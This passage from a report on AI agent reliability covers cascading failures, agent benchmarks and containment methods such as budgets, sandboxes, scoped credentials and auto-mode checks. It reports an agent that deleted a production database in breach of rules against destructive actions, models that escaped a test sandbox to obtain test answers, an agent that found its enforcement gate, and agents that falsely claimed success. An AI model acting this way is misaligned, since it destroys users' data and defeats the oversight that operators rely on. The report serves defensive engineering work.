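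Redundant agents give less protection when they share a model. Suppose three agents vote on each refund and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 5.8% of the time if half of each agent's mistakes come from a weakness all three share. In the second case, running three agents costs three times as much as running one and removes less than half of the errors.

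An ordinary program that lacks permission for an action normally returns an error and stops, whereas an agent may look for another way to finish the task. This makes agents useful when a tool fails or an instruction is incomplete. But engineers often rely on errors to stop a process, and an agent may try to work around them.

### Agents with damaged models

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, deliberately damaged models to see how agents built on them would behave. In each faulty run, the researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the numbers that determine a model's output. This is more damage than the error correction in modern AI chips can repair. They left the agents' tools intact. The experiment covered 6,814 runs on three models (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B), of which over 4,300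 contained a fault.

On a set of smart-home tasks, the damage reduced Qwen3.6's accuracy only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the model produced 51% more output on average. Most of the extra output came from "token storms", in which a model repeats one fragment of text until it reaches a limit.

Whether agents recovered depended on the kind of error. In multi-turn tests, none recovered from a token storm. After a malformed tool call, agents completed the task in 24% of runs with Qwen3.6, 26% with Qwen3.8 and 3% with Granite. Some saw from the next result that their intended change hadn't happened, and others compared the call with the tool's specification. They then sent a corrected call.

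Other faults left the agent fluent but made it choose a wrong number or an unjustified transaction. One fault let a prompt injection succeed, meaning the agent obeyed hostile instructions hidden in the data it read. When Rubey and colleagues ran the same damaged model on the whole set of tests, attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, while success at ordinary tasks went from 56% to 58%. A health check based on ordinary tasks would have passed this model, so the damage is a gray failure. If many agents share the damaged copy, all of them become easier to attack.

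That fault is an extreme case, which the researchers chose because it had already caused a failure. Across all the random faults, the success rate of attacks hardly changed. The experiment also doesn't measure how often such damage occurs in data centres.

Faults in tools are a more everyday problem. For example, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* found that a lost or late reply can lead an agent to repeat an action.

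### The arithmetic of long tasks

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. This is the same calculation as for a request with many hard dependencies.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

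The formula applies only if any mistake ruins the task, but agents can correct some of their mistakes. With 99% success per step, an agent that repairs half of its mistakes completes 61% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes 90%.

Mistakes also cluster, because some tasks are harder than others and one misunderstanding can cause several errors. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and fails 2% of steps on the other half. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks.

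In a rough test using OpenAI's figures, agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer, but more slowly than the simple formula predicts. If agents failed at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring 46% gives 21% for tasks twice as long, but the estimate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. In March, the estimates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, compared with a predicted 5%.

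Agents' success rates also vary with the type of task. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Why success half the time isn't enough

METR, an evaluation organisation, measures agents by their time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that an agent is predicted to complete successfully half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

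This is rapid progress, but the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for production. At that rate, the shop's agent would get 500 of 1,000 complaints wrong, while a 99.9% target allows one error.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 14.5 hours for 50% success but about one hour for 80%. A constant failure rate would have given 4.7 hours at 80%, so the model also failed many short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. Even with a constant failure rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

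Benchmarks also tend to have clearer goals than everyday work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers, but an expert who knows the code may finish up to ten times as fast. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a gap. None of six models, including the two named in the title, met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

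A low success rate can be acceptable if something reliably checks the result. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Retrying works for writing a program with thorough tests, where a failed attempt does no harm, but not for refunds or deletions, where a failed attempt may already have paid the wrong person or destroyed data.

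### When agents pass work to one another

The shop could split the work on each complaint among three agents. One summarises the customer's message, another decides what to offer, and a third carries out the decision and writes the reply. If each is right 95% of the time and nobody corrects a mistake, about 86% of complaints are handled correctly. If the first agent writes "wants a refund" when the customer asked for a replacement, the other two can do their work perfectly and the customer will still get the wrong reply, because neither of them sees the original message.

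The effect of an error depends on how the agents are connected. In a chain, a mistake affects later stages. If one planning agent instructs ten workers, its mistake can reach all ten, so the blast radius is much larger than for a mistake by a single worker.

A checker after each stage can stop errors from passing to the next. If it finds 80% of the mistakes and the agents then correct them, 97% of complaints are handled correctly. But a checker that uses the same model as the agents may overlook the mistakes they make. If it finds only 20% of them, the figure is 88%, barely better than with no checker.

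Xing and Lin warn that agents pursuing their own goals in a shared environment can cause harm together even when each behaves as intended. For example, one of the shop's agents might cut the price of overstocked products while another reorders whatever is selling fast. The price cut raises sales, the sales trigger a new order, and the new stock triggers another price cut. The same kind of cycle keeps a metastable failure going.

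Developers in the survey by Shah and colleagues described related problems in which agents assigned tasks to one another in a circle, or a correctly formatted message changed another agent's goal. One developer called coordination a bigger problem than the failure of individual tools. These accounts show that such failures happen in practice, but not how often.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

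*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an agent that was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is meant for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an API token, a key that authorises requests, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent then made a single request that deleted the production volume and its backups within nine seconds.

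PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's reply, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms much of this account but contradicts some of it:

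| Crane's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token and used it to delete the volume. | Abdelwahab confirms this. |
| The token allowed far more than its purpose required, and the deletion was immediate. | Abdelwahab confirms both. |
| Railway offered no tokens with narrower powers. | Abdelwahab says they existed, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice clear. |
| The backups disappeared with the volume. | Railway's documentation says that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere. |
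| Three months of data were missing. | This was true when Crane wrote, but Railway later recovered all the data. |
| The agent wanted to fix a credential mismatch and assumed that only staging would be affected. | Nobody has independently confirmed the reason. |

The last row rests largely on what the agent wrote when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. Futurism cautions against relying on this explanation. A model's later account of an action is newly generated text and may not describe what caused the action. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent saw deletion as a reasonable step, but Railway's records of the request wouldn't show why the agent sent it.

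The agent's choices still matter. A fixed script would probably have stopped at the mismatched credential, but the agent searched for another key and deleted a volume without finding out what it contained. According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's rules prohibited it from taking destructive actions unasked. Such instructions are part of the text the model reads, so they can influence its choices but can't block a request.

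The missing limits determined how much damage those choices could do. Railway's web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API allowed none. This was dangerous whoever sent the request. Eleven days earlier, in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong production volume through the same API call, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Tom's Hardware also reported that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS incident.

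The recovery depended partly on how the agent had deleted the data. Railway had a snapshot because the agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's own system. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery and was told that the two cases were very different. If the PocketOS agent had used a database command, the three-month-old copy might have been the best available.

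## Which containment methods carry over to AI agents?

The software around an agent's model is ordinary, so the usual containment methods still work there. Each tool call still needs a timeout, and retries need jitter so that agents don't all retry at once. Methods that limit the agent's own choices need more change, because a harmful choice may produce no error and a blocked agent may try to do the same thing another way.

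### From time limits to budgets

An agent can finish every call within its timeout and still run all night, so the whole task also needs a budget. The budget can limit steps, tokens (the pieces of text that model providers charge for), money and irreversible actions. For each complaint, the online shop might allow its complaints agent 40 steps, €0.50 of model use, one refund and no deletions.

Toolkits for building agents already offer some of these limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that one toolkit, LangChain, warns that turning off its limit on repetitions may cause an endless loop. Shah and colleagues found that agents stuck in loops often had a wrong stopping condition.

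*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 budget overruns from public bug reports and warns that a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Many budget checks come too late because they add up the cost only after each call. Overruns can also happen when an agent splits its work among sub-agents that share a budget. If €1 remains and five sub-agents check the budget at the same moment, each finds €1 and makes a €1 call, so together they overspend by €4. In Khan's experiment, sub-agents sharing an unprotected counter exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, but they never did when a lock let only one sub-agent use the counter at a time.

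A safer method is to reserve the highest possible cost before each call and release the unused part afterwards. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, also charges each call to every agent further up the chain, so an agent can't enlarge its budget by starting sub-agents. But reservations tie up money, and Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. That method also can't guarantee that spending stays within the limit when providers charge for a model's hidden reasoning, because the cap on the model's output doesn't cover that reasoning.

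The appropriate step limit for an agent depends on its model. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 82 engineering tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged about 50 recorded events per task, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 337. A limit of 100 events would not affect most of GPT-5.4's runs but would probably cut off many of DeepSeek's.

An agent that runs out of budget may leave work half done. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) therefore treats an exhausted budget as the point at which an agent must stop, hand over to a person or roll back its changes. Handing over and rolling back also use some of the budget, so engineers should reserve part of it for them.

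### Retries need tools that tolerate them

An agent decides for itself whether to repeat a failed action. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), repeating the action is safe only if there is evidence that it didn't happen the first time, if it is idempotent, or if the receiving service recognises duplicates.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) explains why a better model alone can't solve this problem. If a refund request times out, the agent sees the same error whether or not the refund went through, so it can't know whether to try again. To guarantee the right result, the tool must either show whether the refund went through or make repeating the request harmless.

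Wang tested this with three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, by changing the tools while keeping the tasks and failures the same. When a reply was lost after an action had succeeded, tools designed for this situation cut duplicate actions by 57 percentage points. When an interruption left a call unfinished, only agents that could resume the call recovered, and they did so every time. Wang caused these failures deliberately, so the results don't measure how often such failures occur.

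When an ordinary program retries a refund, it repeats exactly the same request, but a model may reword it or change "€40" to "€40.00". If the model generates a new idempotency key each time, or the key depends on the wording, the payment service treats the retry as a new refund. The program around the model should create the key from the order number and the purpose of the payment.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

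A sandbox acts as a bulkhead for an AI agent by limiting which files the agent can change, which network addresses it can reach and how much computing power it can use. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey the research in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* and conclude that agents are safer when the system's structure enforces such boundaries than when a prompt describes them.

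A sandbox can fail to contain an agent if it has a software flaw or is set up incorrectly. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave a test sandbox. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looked up answers through an internet connection that its testers had left open by mistake.

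Engineers should therefore also limit what an agent can do outside its sandbox, which depends largely on its credentials. For a complaint about order 5512, the shop could issue a credential that allows one refund of up to €40 on that order and expires after 15 minutes. If the agent mixes up two orders, the payment service rejects the refund. At PocketOS, by contrast, a token created to manage web addresses could also delete the production database.

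Keeping the key out of the agent's reach is safer still. The agent sends its refund request to a separate program, which checks the request and adds the key. Otherwise, keys can end up in a sandbox by accident. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested coding agents in closed containers and found afterwards that the test program had left four companies' keys where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four, but no agent used another company's key.

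### Widening permissions in stages

A canary release gives new code a small share of the traffic. An agent can also start with a small share of the permissions. The shop might use five stages:

1. The agent drafts replies, and an employee decides what to do.
2. It prepares refunds, and an employee approves each one.
3. It issues refunds of up to €20 by itself, for 5% of customers.
4. It does the same for all customers.
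5. It issues refunds of up to €100.

A new model or a change to the instructions is a new release, so the agent should go back at least one stage.

The evidence for moving to the next stage is harder to collect than with ordinary software, because a program can count errors but a wrong refund looks like any other refund. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, someone has to check about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding an example. An agent that takes 200 actions an hour produces that many in 15 hours, but an employee who spends a minute on each needs 50 hours to check them. A good record at one stage is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle situations that arise only at the next. For example, an agent that has only drafted refunds has never had to deal with a payment that timed out.

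When Anthropic introduced auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, it widened permissions by type of customer. Auto mode replaces a person's approval with an automatic check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), individuals and small teams got it by default from 14 August, while administrators at large organisations had more time to review the change.

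### Circuit breakers for errors and loops

A circuit breaker works for an agent's tools as it does for any other dependency, because a program can count timeouts and errors. But the agent may respond to an open breaker by choosing a different tool. If the refund tool is unavailable, for example, the agent might send the customer a gift voucher, and the customer may also get a refund once the tool recovers. The breaker should therefore cover every tool that can have the same effect.

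Breakers can also stop loops, for instance when an agent makes the same call with the same arguments five times. An agent can get around this rule by changing the arguments slightly, so the total number of calls needs a limit too. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) combines several such limits. Its middle setting allows five consecutive turns with tool calls, 15 calls in total and $0.10 in spending. The spending limit blocks only later calls, so the turn that reaches it can still go over.

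Zou and colleagues (2024) use the name "circuit breakers" for a different technique, which alters a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output.

### Harmful actions that look normal

If an agent refunds the wrong customer, every tool reports success, so a circuit breaker that counts failed calls won't trip. To catch this kind of error, the breaker needs a detector that checks whether each action is harmful.

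Suppose the shop's agents take 200 actions an hour and one in 1,000 is harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Actions per hour | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Harmless | 199.8 | 2.0 |

About 92% of the alarms are false (2.0 ÷ 2.18). For half of them to be real, the detector would have to flag only 0.09% of harmless actions.

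A breaker that stopped the agents at every alarm would stop them about twice an hour, nearly always because of a false alarm. If it waited for three alarms within an hour, false alarms alone would still trip it in about a third of all hours, while a single disastrous deletion would not trip it on its own. A breaker for a failing dependency can wait for more evidence because one more failed call does little harm, whereas one more deletion can do serious harm.

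It is therefore better to block only the flagged action and let the agent continue, as auto mode does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that quickly checks each of the riskier actions, then examines those it flags more carefully. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. Because a program can count blocks, auto mode can also use a circuit breaker. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the program asks a person how to proceed, or shuts the agent down if nobody is available.

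In Anthropic's tests on its employees' work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. At these rates, 83% of the alarms in the shop example would still be false, but the agent would usually only have to try again after each one.

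Human approval can be much less reliable than automated blocking. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. They also became less careful, rejecting about 17% early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so an engineer responsible for a production database would probably do better. But real users approve 97% of requests, which suggests many hardly read them.

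Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 20% of the others. The test covered tasks such as deleting old branches of code and cancelling jobs, with requests that ranged from vague to specific. By its count, 51 of the 115 misses never reached the check, because auto mode lets agents take some actions unchecked, such as editing files inside the project.

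The results differ partly because a command that is obviously dangerous in itself is easier to catch than one that is dangerous only because the user didn't ask for it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but misclassified the command as approved by the user.

### Limits on rates and amounts

A circuit breaker can limit amounts without detecting whether an action is harmful. For example, the shop could limit refunds to €50 each and €500 an hour in total, so its agents couldn't pay out more than €500 an hour by mistake, whatever the cause. The hourly limit is needed because an agent could get around the €50 limit by splitting a €150 refund into three. It must apply to all agents together, since 20 agents with separate hourly limits could pay out €10,000 an hour.

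Limits on how much one command can affect are most useful against large-scale mistakes. Anthropic reports that an agent inside the company tried to end processes across about 2,000 "pods", which are groups of running programs. Auto mode blocked the command, but a simple limit of 20 pods per command would have too.

Limiting the number of actions an agent can take doesn't help when one permitted action is enough to cause serious harm. For example, an agent could delete a shop's order database in a single action, so the shop has to require approval for the deletion, delay it or make sure it can be undone.

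### Snapshots, staging and compensation

A snapshot lets engineers return files or a database to an earlier state. Staging delays changes until they have been checked. A compensating action, such as refunding a mistaken charge, counteracts something that has already happened.

AgentRewind saves a snapshot of an agent's files, and of the text the model has read, each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point and continue with a short note about what went wrong. Zhuang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 completed 62% of 82 tasks without AgentRewind and 88% with it. When they continued each of 50 stuck runs both ways, agents completed 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers, the improvement was smaller, from 79% to 83%.

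Restoring only part of an agent's state can be worse than restoring none of it. When the researchers restored the text but not the files, agents completed 44% of tasks, fewer than with no rewinding. The text no longer matched the files, which still contained the abandoned changes. When they restored only the files, agents completed 66%. Restarting a stuck agent may therefore achieve little if it receives the same text, which still contains its mistaken conclusions.

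The tests suited this method well because, after each attempt, the test program described the first requirement that the agent had failed to meet. An agent that has refunded the wrong customer usually gets no such message. AgentRewind also restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't take back a request to another company's service.

Staging a command can reveal harm before it happens. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs a command in a sandbox, then shows an automatic approver what changed. In one test, a user asked for a database update, and the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode had allowed the command because it was what the user had requested. The sandbox report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough evidence to block the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. The sandbox added about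 half a second to each command that the approver allowed. This method works well for files and databases, but a sandbox can't safely test a real payment.

Some designs treat an agent's whole task like a database transaction. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), the system makes changes final only if the result meets set conditions. Otherwise, it reverses the changes or compensates for them. *POLAR* (2026) describes a similar system, STRATUS, which records each action so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse it.

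Compensation is less dependable than a snapshot. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for relying on a language model to find the compensating action, since the model may invent an unsuitable one. Having developers specify the action when they write the tool is safer, but compensation can still fail, for instance if a customer has already spent money that the shop paid by mistake.

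Nothing can undo a message that someone has read or a secret that has leaked. The shop can delay irreversible actions until every reversible step has succeeded, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that an employee can cancel them.

Researchers have paid little attention to how well recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found rollback in only 27 of the 435 items it covered and found no measurements of recovery.

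### How to stop an agent

Telling a model to stop only adds another instruction to the text it reads. Ending its process is more reliable, but any programs it has started may keep running, and services may still carry out requests it has already sent. Stopping an agent completely therefore takes several steps:

1. Block new tool calls from outside the agent, for example in the program that passes its requests to the tools.
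2. Revoke its credentials, including any it found or created during the task.
3. Stop its sub-agents, background programs and scheduled jobs. Engineers need a record of everything each agent has started.
4. Check the outcome of every action that a tool hasn't confirmed.
5. Finish or undo any half-done work, using separate credentials.

Revoking a credential doesn't always work immediately, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. An agent that takes 200 actions an hour could take 50 more with a token that has 15 minutes left, or 4,800 more with one that has a day left. Short token lifetimes therefore limit the damage even when revocation fails.

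Sub-agents need checks of their own. A sub-agent treats the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so a task the user never wanted can look authorised. Anthropic's system can block such a task when the main agent hands it over. It also checks the sub-agent's actions at the end, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new mistakes. If the shop stops an agent after it has issued a refund but before it has closed the complaint, another agent may pick up the complaint and refund the customer again. The shop should keep the complaint out of the queue until somebody has checked what happened.

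### Reduced service and provider outages

An agent that reaches a limit can often continue in a reduced mode, in which it only reads data or drafts actions for a person to approve. Reading can still cause harm, so an agent in this mode shouldn't be able to send customer data outside the company. An agent can also deliver a less thorough result. *MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that can run several attempts and check them against one another. If the budget for this runs out, it returns the best answer it has checked so far.

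Handing a task to a person works only if someone is available. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unattended run that has been blocked too often waits until someone opens the session and answers, so the system should also alert someone.

The person taking over needs a log of the agent's actions, because the agent's own report may be wrong. In 11 of 36 steps in Dhuri's study, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although its work failed more than half of the hidden tests. The agent had passed its own tests but misjudged what the task required.

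Employees may not be able to take over all the work when many agents fail at once. If the shop's agents handle 600 complaints an hour and its employees can handle 60, nine in ten complaints must wait during a complete outage. The shop needs to decide in advance which complaints to handle first.

Such an outage can easily happen if all the agents depend on one model provider. If the provider's models fail, as Google's Gemini models did in February 2026, every agent may stop in the middle of a task and then resume at the same time when the models recover. The agents need to save their progress so that they don't repeat completed actions, and to wait a random time before resuming so that they don't overload the provider.

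A second provider can help, but switching to another model is riskier than switching to a spare server, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. The shop could send the second model a few complaints every day, so that it has a record of the model's performance before an emergency, and give the model narrower permissions at first. The second provider also needs enough capacity for all the customers who switch to it at the same time.

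If a language model also checks the agent's actions, an outage can disable that check too. After its 2025 outage, Google Cloud decided to let requests through when a quota check fails. For an agent's permissions, the system should instead block any action it can't check, because that is safer.

### What current guidance recommends

OWASP, a community of software security experts, drew on more than 100 contributors for its list of the ten main risks of agent applications (OWASP, 2025). One entry, ASI08, covers cascading failures. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads work on the list, describes a cascading failure in *Agentic Security* as a single fault or malicious event that spreads through connected agents and does more harm with each automatic action. In one example, a security agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack, and other agents trust its alert and disconnect systems, causing an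 outage.

Sotiropoulos recommends limiting the blast radius by setting rate limits and separating agents from one another. The same presentation also recommends restricting agents' access to tools and requiring approval for individual actions. *OWASP ASI08*, a summary by PointGuard AI, which sells such protections, also recommends issuing credentials only when an agent needs them and placing circuit breakers between agents that plan and agents that act.

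A circuit breaker between the planning and acting agents in Sotiropoulos's example would need to recognise the false alert, which again requires a good detector. A limit on how many systems the agents may disconnect in an hour would contain the damage without a detector.

OWASP's list is based mainly on experts' judgment and past incidents. Controlled experiments, mostly in simulated environments, support some of the methods more directly, particularly locked budgets, tools that tolerate repeated requests, and rollback. Automatic checks on actions are widely used, but in tests of auto mode the miss rate ranged from about 6%, for simulated data theft, to 81% in the outside test. The case for short-lived credentials, staged permissions and circuit breakers between agents still comes mostly from experience with ordinary software.

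### Limits and instructions

Reliability methods generally assume that a component won't try to get around its limits. A web server doesn't search for another password when a circuit breaker refuses its call, but an agent might. It therefore matters a lot whether a limit is enforced outside the model or only given to it as an instruction.

Dhuri tested a one-page file of rules, which only some agents received, and a separate program, the gate, that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. The tasks tempted agents to cross boundaries, for example by using a forbidden route or deleting data. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three without the rules and two with them. The gate blocked all five attempts. Without the gate, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

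Because of a setup mistake, no agent faced the simulated service with the rules but without the gate, so the experiment can't show how much the rules helped on their own. But the gate worked whether or not an agent followed the rules. The rules also lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99% to 68%, because the agent put one of them ahead of what the task required.

Willison prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections to a check by a language model, which may give different answers to the same question. The sandbox is the better choice for preventing anything an agent must never do. But fixed limits can't depend on whether the user wanted a particular file deleted, so the model check is still useful for actions that the sandbox allows.

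Limits outside the model can fail too, and an agent may be more likely than an ordinary program to find the weak point. In one of Dhuri's runs, an agent listed the programs running in its container and found the gate among them. Engineers can use past rates to estimate how often an ordinary program will hit a flaw in its sandbox, but that estimate may be far too low for an agent that is looking for another way to finish its task. Engineers should therefore test the sandbox with capable agents that are trying to get out.

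## Can AI agents be trusted to operate production systems?

Some companies now have AI agents do the work of reliability engineers, responding to alarms and repairing production systems. How far to trust such an agent depends mostly on which part of that work it does.

### Four jobs with different risks

Suppose an alarm reports at 3 a.m. that payments are failing at the online shop. Someone has to decide whether the alarm is real, find the cause, choose a repair and carry it out.

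| Job | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|
| Sorting alarms | A real outage continues because nobody looks at it |
| Diagnosing the cause | Engineers lose time on the wrong component |
| Proposing a repair | A tired engineer approves a harmful change |
| Carrying out the repair | The outage gets worse, or data disappears |

Only the last job requires permission to change the production system, but sorting alarms can still do harm. If 20 of the shop's 1,000 alarms a month are real and an agent wrongly dismisses 5% of those 20, it hides one real problem a month.

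### How agents perform on test incidents

AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft Research, tests agents on a live system. It deploys a small cloud application and injects a fault, which the agent may have to detect, locate, diagnose or repair (*RIVA*, 2026). In early results on a similar benchmark, agents resolved only 11.4% of the reliability scenarios (Jha et al., *ITBench*, 2025).

A newer version, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), tests diagnosis alone. Agents search saved logs and measurements from 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers, and name the components responsible. An agent scores zero if it misses any root cause, and loses points for naming components that did not cause the incident. Claude Opus 4.7 led in May with 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

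*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 live problems that they had to both diagnose and repair. The best diagnosis rate was 72.6% (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) and the best repair rate was 78.5% (Stratus, a specialised agent, with the same model). Agents still fixed the problem 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong diagnosis, sometimes by matching a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy.

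Agents did much worse on kinds of failure that older benchmarks lack. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 28% of problems of the new kinds. One new problem was a retry storm caused by a 50-millisecond timeout, up to 30 retries and a brief shortage of processor time. No agent identified both interacting causes in any metastable failure. Unrelated minor faults also misled the agents, which tended to pursue the first anomaly they found.

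Even a correct diagnosis often leads to the wrong repair. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 302 incidents in one shopping application. The strongest language-model systems identified the faulty service at least 91% of the time but chose a valid repair at most 60% of the time. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, methods that could propose repairs chose an invalid one in 40% to 62% of cases. For example, they might restart a service when the problem was the DNS lookup it relied on.

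*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these repair tests. Agents had an hour to repair a live application, in 20 tasks across three applications. The test program then checked that the service worked under continuing traffic, that the repair would last, that data was intact and that the agent had changed only what it was allowed to. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all settings for how long a model reasons, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 54% and the two weakest models 26%.

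The agents usually found the repair quickly, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs they carried out every step of the reference solution, yet 41% of those runs failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, often because a backlog or damaged records remained. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, for instance by fixing a connection limit and then raising it too far. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised the pass rate only from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

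Fu and colleagues also cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. That gap may not hold for other systems or newer models, but it is a reason not to treat 64% as close to human performance.

### What a test incident leaves out

Some tests of AI agents have been too easy to pass. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that just keeps restarting components can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because restarting clears the alarm without fixing the defect.

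In benchmarks, the agent is usually told that something is wrong and given one incident at a time, and the system is reset afterwards. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed these simplifications in *SRE-Marathon*. They injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and woke the agent every two minutes to read the accumulated alarms. The best of the ten methods, which used fixed rules to group alarms and a language model for the rest of the work, scored 41.3 out of 100. A program with fixed rules and no language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

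In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, the agent left customers with more failed or slow requests than when nobody intervened, though the difference was sometimes tiny. But the test was much harsher than a normal on-call shift, because each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes and the agent had less than two minutes per turn. The models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were also not the strongest available.

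All of these tests also have a known answer, because someone planted the fault. Engineers in a real outage may face a combination of faults that nobody has imagined, while other teams are changing the same system. The evidence may be scattered, as it was at Microsoft in November 2026. But tests can also underrate agents, since a company can give its own agent years of notes on past incidents.

### The Kiro team's night shift

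The team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses a Kiro agent to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from one AI model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, narrowing the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem. The engineer on call replied with one sentence choosing what to do next.

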